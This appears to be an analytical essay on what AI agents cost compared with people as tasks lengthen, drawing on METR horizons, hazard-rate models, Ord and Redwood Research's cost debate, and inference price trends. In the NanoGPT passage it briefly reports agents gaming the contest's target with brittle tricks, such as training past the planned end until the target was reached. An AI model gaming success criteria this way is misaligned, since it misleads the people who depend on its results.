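If the agent could stop at the moment of a fatal error instead of working on to the end, the expected cost would fall to c · (H/ln 2) · (2^(t/H) − 1). The break-even length would rise from 33 hours to 52, but the cost would still grow exponentially with task length.

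Human checking, by contrast, lowers the break-even length. If a person spends a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, each hour of task length costs $30 instead of $10, and the break-even length falls to 17 hours. Even if computation were free, it would be only 23 hours, because the reviewer would still have to review every failed attempt. Work that software can check, such as code with a complete set of tests, avoids most of this expense.

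Some failures also cause damage that a restart cannot undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Running the agent again would not unsend the message, and the cost formula does not include that damage.

### Tasks with parts that can be checked separately

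Restarting from the beginning is wasteful if most of the work was sound. Suppose the task divides into m equal parts, and the buyer can check each one before the next begins. Each part has length t/m and costs c · (t/m) · 2^(t/(mH)) on average. Adding up the m parts gives:

C = c · t · 2^(t/(mH))

Splitting a task into m parts divides the exponent by m, so the break-even length is m times greater. With four parts, it rises from 33 hours to 133 hours. The 80-hour task that cost $204,800 in one piece costs $3,200 in four.

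The improvement is larger still if parts keep a fixed length as tasks grow. With ten-hour parts and a ten-hour half-life, each part takes two attempts on average, regardless of the length of the whole task. The cost is then $20 per human-hour for a task of 80 hours or 8,000, so it no longer limits task length. This remains true if checks cost money. If each check took a person half an hour and cost $50, the best choice would be parts of about six and a half hours, at roughly $28 per human-hour, which is still well below the $100 wage.

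The checks have to be reliable, however. If the check in the ten-hour example misses one failure in ten, then for every 100 attempts, 50 are correct and pass, and five are wrong but also pass. This means 91% of accepted parts are correct, and an 80-hour task made of eight such parts has only a 47% chance of being correct. A small rate of missed errors thus gives the whole task a new half-life, about 73 hours in this example, and the buyer may not discover the problem until the end.

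Whether a long task can be divided in this way depends on the work. A large program with clear interfaces may be divisible, but debugging a complex system usually isn't, because nobody can specify the parts beforehand. In research, every experiment can pass its checks even though the question was badly chosen. The case for a cost wall is therefore strongest for work in which early mistakes are discovered late.

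### If the hazard falls during a task

A constant hazard is only the simplest possibility. The Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of survival, adds a shape parameter κ:

p = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so the agent becomes less likely to fail in each further hour, and if κ is above 1, the hazard rises. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, compared with about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but there was no link between κ and model size.

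In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and withdrew his claim that a constant hazard rate is the best description, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He reads most AI agents as clustering around κ = 0.6.

METR's own curve also implies a slower decline in success rate as tasks get longer. With slope β, the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), so the expected number of attempts is 1 + (t/H)^β, which grows as a power of task length rather than exponentially. The next table applies the three curves to the example above, with the same half-success point of ten hours and the same prices. For METR's curve, it uses β = 0.585, the slope implied by the first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5.

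| Success curve | Cost of 80 hours | Cost of a month | Break-even | Break-even if c halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | $204,800 | $178 million | 33 hours | 43 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | $8,900 | $71,000 | 74 hours | 115 hours |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.585 | $3,500 | $10,300 | 428 hours | 1,530 hours |

All three agents have the same 50% horizon, yet the cost of a month's work differs among them by a factor of about 17,000. METR's curve still has a break-even length, but no wall in the earlier sense, because halving the price more than triples the break-even length. This result is sensitive to the slope, though. METR later found that a fitting mistake had made all its curves slightly too flat, and with β = 0.8 the break-even length would be 156 hours.

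The data are not enough to determine which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. METR compared about a dozen curves on task families it had left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and the Weibull did nearly as well as the standard logistic. METR did not include the pure exponential. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so every figure in the table comes from extending a curve beyond the range of the data.

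### Why an average can make the hazard seem to fall

A success curve can flatten at long durations even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they proceed. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of four hours for half of the tasks and 40 hours for the rest. The average success rate is then 51% at ten hours and 25% at 40 hours, whereas a single half-life of ten hours would give only 6% at 40 hours. The hazard appears to fall because almost all the harder tasks have failed by then, and the remaining successes come from the easier ones.

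Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's type can distinguish the two explanations when β is at most 1. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish them. If the hazard within each task is constant, two successful runs are as likely as one successful run of a task twice as long. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. That length should be less than half the horizon if the hazard falls during a task, and more than half if the hazard rises.

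This test gave no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model when applied to METR's published runs. In the original release, pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the revised release, they suggested one for only three of five. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, they suggested a rising hazard for none of the ten leading models. The result also relies on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as that repeated runs do not share hidden causes of failure. Even if these assumptions hold, an apparently rising hazard might only mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Experiments that vary the length of a single task would be needed to distinguish this from a hazard that rises with length itself.

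The distinction matters to a buyer because restarting works differently in the two cases. In the mixture above, the easier 40-hour tasks need two attempts per success and the harder ones need 1,024, although the average success rate of 25% suggests four. *The Retry Tax* (2026) makes the related argument that retrying the same task unchanged can raise the cost per completion. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs are much more often all successes or all failures than independent attempts would be. A buyer should therefore try each task once or a few times and then give the remaining tasks to a person. Some very long tasks would be cheap to automate while others of the same length remained impractical, and the average cost curve would describe neither kind well.

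### Recovering from errors and rereading the context

An agent that notices its errors can repair them without restarting, so only the errors it fails to repair count towards the hazard. If it makes r errors per hour and recovers from a share f of them, the hazard is r · (1 − f). If r stays the same, raising f from 90% to 95% halves the hazard and doubles the half-life.

People seem to recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours and more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the success rate at 12 hours would be about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6%, but that calculation halves the success rate with each doubling of task length, whereas a constant hazard halves it every 1.5 hours.) Better recovery would explain the difference, but so would a mixture of more and less able people.

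Repairing errors also adds work. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If repairs quadrupled the running cost in the illustrative example, from $10 to $40 per human-hour, without lengthening the half-life, the break-even would fall from 33 hours to 13. But if, at that same cost, they fixed nine out of ten errors that would otherwise be fatal, the half-life would rise from ten hours to 100 and the break-even to 132 hours.

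Even without errors, the cost of a run can grow faster than its length, because a language model reads its context at each step. The context includes the instructions, the model's earlier steps and the results of its tools. If each step adds *a* tokens and the model rereads everything, it reads a total of *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 1,000 tokens per step, that is about 5 million tokens for 100 steps and about 500 million for 1,000 steps, so a task ten times as long requires about a hundred times as much reading.

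Measured token counts suggest that rereading earlier text accounts for much of a long task's token use. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 27.9 million tokens and 214 calls per task. That is about 130,000 tokens per call, most of which were presumably text from earlier calls.

In the example, suppose that the ratio of rereading costs to all other costs grows in proportion to task length and reaches 1 at 20 hours. An attempt at a task of t hours then costs c · t · (1 + t/20). An agent that never failed would cost more than a person on tasks longer than 180 hours. One with a ten-hour half-life would cost more beyond 22 hours, compared with 33 hours without the rereading cost. Developers can slow the growth by reusing stored results of earlier reading, which lowers the price of each reread token. They can stop it by replacing old text with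 summaries, so that the context never exceeds a fixed size, but a summary may omit something a later step needs, which raises the hazard.

### Whether a cost wall would limit growth

Even the steepest of these cost curves does not by itself cap task length. Under a constant hazard, the break-even length is a fixed multiple of the half-life, 3.3 times in the example. If H doubles every four months and prices stay the same, the longest task worth buying also doubles every four months, so the cost limit leaves the growth rate unchanged.

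Useful task length would stop growing only if better agents also cost more per human-hour of task. Suppose this cost, c, doubled each time the half-life did, starting again from $10 and ten hours. The break-even length, the longest task worth giving to the agent, would rise from 33 hours to 46 and then to 53. After the third doubling, with a half-life of 80 hours and a cost of $80 per human-hour, it would fall to 26 hours, even though the measured horizon had grown eightfold.

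## What AI agents cost compared with people

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's cost per human-hour has risen as horizons have lengthened. METR's headline figures cannot be used to settle this, because METR lets agents keep spending until their success rate stops rising and often pays for much more computation than they needed to reach that point. Total spending therefore overstates the cost of reaching a horizon, by an amount that differs from model to model.

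### Ord's reading of METR's cost curves

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* suggested that part of the growth in task length came from rising spending on inference. He estimated that tokens generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold over seven years. The longest horizon grew less than 10,000-fold over the same period, from two seconds to just under five hours, so agents were generating more than ten times as many tokens per hour of human working time. The models had also become about 4,000 times larger. Large efficiency gains lowered costs, however, so token counts alone could not show whether agents had become more expensive, and Ord looked for dollar costs.

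He measures the hourly cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% horizon divided by that horizon in human hours.

Ord read the figures off a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the horizon against spending per task for several agents and for people. If h(x) is the horizon an agent reaches with x dollars per task, its hourly cost is x / h(x). Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The human curve is close to the line for $120 an hour, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first, then bend and flatten.

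Ord calls the cheapest point on an agent's curve its sweet spot. The slope there is exactly 1. Below that budget, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and above it by less. Ord also describes this as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, but on a curve of this shape they set in somewhat earlier. He marks the start of the plateau with a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to 0.1 and spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that 0.1 is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

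The table gives his readings for three models, with the hourly cost also expressed as a fraction of the human rate of $120.

| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 0.33 |
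| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | 2.9 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 per attempt on 45-minute tasks and $240 on two-hour tasks, so tasks 2.7 times as long cost 25 times as much to attempt. An attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, while a person would charge $180. Half of the attempts at a model's 50% horizon fail, so each success costs about twice as much as an attempt.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, practical use of AI would fall further and further behind METR's trend, because tasks at each new horizon would be too expensive when a model first reached it.

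Ord notes substantial caveats. According to METR's page, the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were still estimates based on an older model, o1, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. A threefold correction would bring o3's $350 down to $117, just below the human rate. Some curves jump at the end because the model gave its answer only at the last moment, which hides its earlier progress. The sample is small, and Ord did not calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date.

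A later METR chart, from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, measures spending in tokens instead of dollars. METR put that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Ord found the same correlation among the additional models on the chart, but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. He takes the smaller gap as a sign that the dollar costs for OpenAI's models were somewhat too high.

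Ord's figures also show that models with similar horizons can differ widely in cost. Grok 4, released three months after o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes and reached its final plateau at $13 an hour, compared with $350 for o3. Even after a threefold correction, o3 would cost nine times as much. Because costs vary this much between models of similar ability, a correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence on whether longer horizons themselves raise the hourly cost.

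### Larger tasks or more computation per task

An agent's bill can rise because it takes on larger tasks or because it uses more computation on a task of the same size. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that only the second should count as inference scaling. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent costs a tenth as much for the same work. The agent then costs $12 for a one-hour task and $96 for an eight-hour task, and the cost ratio is 0.1 for both. A better model could take on even longer tasks at the same ratio. If a developer instead spends $96 on the one-hour task to make success more likely, the ratio rises to 0.8. Another eightfold increase would make the agent far more expensive than the person.

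Redwood expects each model's horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first, as it does for people, and then to flatten. It expects this flattening to come later for more capable models. If progress happens this way, a new model reaches a longer horizon at the same cost relative to a human's, and it costs more only because the task is larger. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. It allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost.

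The post gives reasons for this view but no measurements, and its charts use invented data. One of its guesses, which can be compared with Ord's readings, is that in areas where results are easy to check, eight times as much computation doubles the horizon across a wide range of budgets. By that rule, lengthening tasks 2.7-fold would cost 19 times as much, close to the 25-fold increase on GPT-5's curve. The two sides therefore largely agree that the last stretch of a single model's horizon is expensive, but they disagree about whether successive models have had to go further into that stretch.

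A second Redwood Research post examines this using the costs of agents' runs on METR's tasks. It finds that the ratio of agent cost to human cost at the 50% horizon has not risen over time, and that among completed tasks, the ratio is no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Horizons still double about every three months when agents' spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

The result with capped spending is the strongest evidence against Ord's conclusion. Under a fixed cap, developers cannot lengthen horizons by letting the cost ratio rise, so the growth must come from better models or cheaper computation. The result for completed tasks is weaker evidence because the long tasks an agent completes may be the ones that suit it, and their cost excludes the money it spent on tasks it failed.

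If agents are expensive at the plateau, employers would have to wait longer for cheap agents that can do the same tasks. Suppose the horizon with costs capped at 1/32 of human cost is a quarter of the horizon without a cap. If both horizons double every three months, cheap agents would always reach a given task length six months after expensive ones. Ord predicts that the delay will grow, which would require the capped horizon to double more slowly than the uncapped one.

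The two analyses also depend on the prices of OpenAI's early reasoning models. At a human wage of $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 of human cost is $3.75 an hour. In Ord's readings, o3 cost at least $40 an hour at every task length, so it would have had no measurable horizon under that cap, while Grok 4 would have been well under it near the task length where its hourly cost was lowest. Errors in the prices of a few models could therefore create or hide a trend in the cost ratio.

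### Where additional tokens stop helping

METR's method relies on agents reaching a plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested how far success rates keep rising when agents can use many more tokens than usual. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, replaced older text with summaries when the context grew too long, and let the model submit answers repeatedly. On five benchmarks, they compared attempts with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they used earlier data in which the model always received this feedback.

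They counted a curve as having levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. They estimated this slope from the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve had levelled off if doubling the budget to the limit added less than 0.3 points.

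| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six |
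| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | a few |
| Hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

The plateau thus depends on both the kind of work and the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most later ones. On the simulated attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it couldn't get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the 32 stages. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau may also result from their simple agent software. Their FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems.

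Agents often stopped before using all their tokens. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A larger token budget alone would have changed little on those tasks, because the model was no longer producing new answers.

Splitting a token budget among separate attempts helped on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of ten attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens, was correct on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath the score rose only from 63% to 65%, and three newer models did worse with ten short attempts. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks where this was tested, so restarting a failed task may become less useful as models improve. The ten-attempt scores count a question as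 solved if any attempt was correct, so a buyer who can't tell which answer is right would benefit less than they suggest.

These results give some support to both sides of the cost dispute. Newer models usually achieved more at large budgets and began solving tasks with fewer tokens, which is the improvement at equal spending that Redwood describes. They also kept improving at budgets where some older models had stopped improving, so reaching a new model's full ability can require more spending than before, as Ord suspects. McFadyen and colleagues attributed the gains between generations mainly to models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, while token savings were uneven. They did not compare the models' costs with people's, so their data cannot show whether the cost ratio rose.

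### METR's expenditure horizon

A more direct comparison uses the budget at which people become better value than agents, which METR (2026) calls the expenditure horizon. METR introduced the measure in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, they have set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

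In a note published three days later, METR (2026) defines the expenditure horizon formally. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's, the horizon is

X = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

This is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person. The definition assumes that agents progress quickly at first and then fall behind as returns diminish, as they usually did in earlier tests.

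METR estimated the cost of human work from interviews and code. Two leading contributors it interviewed had spent a total of about 142 hours on six records that reduced training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. After METR raised those estimates to match the interviews, they came to around 16 hours for each 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

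Six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, then worked alone to improve on a record training time of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and graphics processors. METR later reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times because training times vary by chance.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons (break-even budgets) were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work. GPT-5.5 came second, with a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%.

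These amounts depend strongly on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR's own recalculation shows.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost moves the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, which would make the true horizons longer. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year on thinking and discussion that he did not assign to any particular record, while METR estimates only 1,650 hours of work for all contributors over two years.

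Other parts of the comparison favor the agents. Only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes that the contest's maintainer would have accepted. He rejected others as brittle, such as training past the planned end until the model happened to reach the target. Much of what he would have accepted was fine adjustment of settings, which he considered less useful for other models.

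Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks its software encouraged wasteful experiments. METR doubts that more efficient software would change the result much, because the agents' progress had nearly stopped by the end. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said ideas had been the bottleneck.

Running an agent twice does not give twice the improvement, even if the agent beats a person at $1,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so the first run uses up most of the ones within reach and the second finds little that is new. This differs from the problem of errors accumulating over a long task, because restarting can overcome random errors at extra cost but cannot find improvements beyond the model's ability.

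The expenditure horizon therefore depends on the problem and on how much work has already gone into it. NanoGPT had been through two years of optimisation, including some by AI, which left fewer easy gains for the agents. The expenditure horizon will also stop being a useful measure of progress once an agent does better than people at every budget, because the two curves will no longer cross. METR suggests then comparing what people and agents spend to reach the same score, which is the inverse of the cost ratio.

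### Cost data on models from the second half of 2026

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's contest did not include the newest models of the time (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5). It also reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 achieves similar results with 26% fewer computing steps on average.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report newer figures, much more favourable to AI, from *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each. The experts and models proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved results comparable to the best expert attempt on each task with 2.3 times less processor time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

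An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the processor, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on the same basis. The ratio, 0.031, happens to nearly equal the 1/32 in Redwood's capped comparison. At the experts' wage of $119 an hour, $9,123 pays for at most 77 hours, so the agent cost about $4 per human-hour on tasks that took people up to two working weeks. The benchmark compares each model with the best of several experts, so a buyer who wanted that quality from people would probably have to pay for more than one attempt.

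METR's agents compared far less well with people on NanoGPT, probably because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model METR tested there and because the TasteVal tasks were new problems on which nobody had yet found the easy improvements.

The TasteVal tasks also have quick, reliable scores, which most research lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency in processor time fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times, though four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts had access to the scores, so the second figure understates how Opus 5 would compare with people under equal conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 model submissions, and it found no newly invented components.

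An agent's cost also depends heavily on engineering. In their preliminary tests, better reuse of text the model had already processed cut the cost of the model that planned the experiments about fivefold, without changing its performance. That is larger than the threefold correction that would bring o3's hourly cost below the human rate in Ord's chart. A high cost ratio in any one test may therefore reflect inefficient software more than the needs of the task.

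Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5 to think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53%. The processor time it needed then fell by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

The last few points of performance can be particularly expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026, scoring each by the best of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.018 higher than GPT-5.5 (0.790 against 0.772) but cost more than five times as much, averaging $89.90 per task against $16.50. Two cheaper models, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cost around $4 per task but scored lower. METR's headline horizons compare the leading models at their peak, which can make AI look much more expensive than it is for a buyer who accepts slightly lower performance.

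*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each, along with credit for calling models, and asked people to rate the models they trained. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all its credit, $288. Agents that used more GPU time did not tend to train better-rated models (correlation −0.21). Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each. The agents differed in ability, so this comparison cannot show what any one of them would have gained from a larger budget.

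*Infrathon* (2026) comes closer to that, with 150 runs in which agents tried to speed up the software that AI runs on. Many runs were near their final score halfway through. Among those that had made progress by then, the median gain in the second half was 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single long run also beat the best of several shorter runs with the same total processor time. So long runs can be worth paying for even when most progress comes early, particularly if a buyer cannot tell beforehand which ones will improve late.

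When work consists of many separate items, cost can stay proportional to the amount of work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) calculated the cost of having AI agents produce training tasks, including the cost of rejected tasks. Sessions averaged 41 to 48 minutes, but a usable result took 202 to 410 minutes, mainly because many attempts failed. Longer sessions produced more usable results at roughly the same cost per result.

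## Falling prices, total spending and the supply of computing

The price of a given level of AI performance falls several-fold each year, but using the best available model keeps getting more expensive. Falling prices determine how soon ordinary buyers can afford a task that at first only an expensive model could do. The rising cost of the best models affects how much money and how many chips developers need for each further doubling of task length.

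### Cheaper capabilities and a more expensive frontier

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer and fitted

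log(price of a run) = b₀ + b₁ · logit(score) + b₂ · t

Here t is time, so b₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. The main fits used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. At a fixed score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the mathematics contest and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure matters most for task length but is the least certain. It comes from 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of about 50% a year.

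To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to these models, so their prices should include little markup. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of roughly three for better algorithms. With closed models included, prices fell faster, by a further factor of 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 in mathematics, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to stronger competition.

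Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with falling prices because each gain at the frontier needs much more inference. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark, so the rate of increase is less certain than the increase itself.

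Higher spending also explains less of the progress on software tasks than on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, compared with 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% in mathematics. This fits Redwood Research's finding that agents' cost ratio on METR's tasks has not risen.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported an even faster fall in prices. Its study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracks the cheapest model that can reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports an average fall of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached a given GPQA score for $0.30 per question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

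Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Sustained for a full year, those rates would cut prices 75-fold and 4.7-fold. The study suggests, without testing the idea, that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. It also warns that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks, and that few real buyers constantly switch to the cheapest model. None of the five benchmarks consists of long tasks.

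### Price per token and price per completed task

The price of a completed task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so a task can become cheaper even as the price per token rises. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Conversely, a task can cost more on a model with cheaper tokens if that model needs a very long chain of thought.

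Posted prices for existing models rarely change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by about 7% a year. The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), because companies released better models at prices close to those of the old ones. The price for a given level of capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

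Zhu's estimate depends on the benchmarks that link older and newer models. Six of the nine that could be tested behaved differently for later models, which is consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Without those six, the estimated fall is only 29% to 32% a year, depending on how Zhu treats measurement error.

Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell. Two versions of the index rise and one falls, and every confidence interval includes zero. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had measured tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to all earlier months, so the index cannot reflect models becoming more or less concise. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

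| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | Tokens | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, constant capability | Tokens | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs, constant score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Pplware | Benchmark questions, cheapest model | From 2023 | 13-fold |

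The estimates differ partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Epoch follows a buyer who always takes the cheapest option. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

Even a price per token is an average of several prices. In the coding runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), with models set to low effort, stored text that the model reread made up 90% of tokens but only 27% of the bill, while output made up under 4% of tokens and 54% of the bill. At the highest effort, rereading rose to 38% of the bill. Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token, so it may not track the cost of a long agent run well.

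### How long a new capability stays expensive

Epoch AI accepts much of the argument made by Ord, whose estimates of agents' hourly costs started this debate. It agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the user pays for those steps every time, whereas a developer can spread training costs over many users. Epoch also agrees that buying more inference often seems more efficient than buying more reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference.

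It disputes that the burden lasts. Ord compared models that were state of the art at release, so his figures cannot show how far the price of the same ability later falls. Developers can train smaller models on the output of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly and run them on better chips. Epoch estimates that, together, these changes cut the price very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 to do so, a 10-fold annual fall would reduce the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

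Epoch also questions Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more inference. The estimate starts from an OpenAI chart for its o1 model, in which 100 times more inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The chart had few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. Better training algorithms can also make the curve much steeper.

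The next table shows how long a buyer would wait for an agent to become as cheap as a person. The slowest rate of price decline in the table, 1.7-fold a year, is the one Gundlach and colleagues found for the least capable models on GPQA Diamond.

| Cost ratio at release | 1.7-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 52 months | 17 months | 12 months |
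| 100 | 104 months | 34 months | 24 months |

On Ord's reading, o3 cost about three times as much as a person at its full horizon, so if prices fell at Epoch's rates, its cost would have matched a person's in six to eight months. Epoch acknowledges that the decline in prices may slow. Models below some size may not make good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

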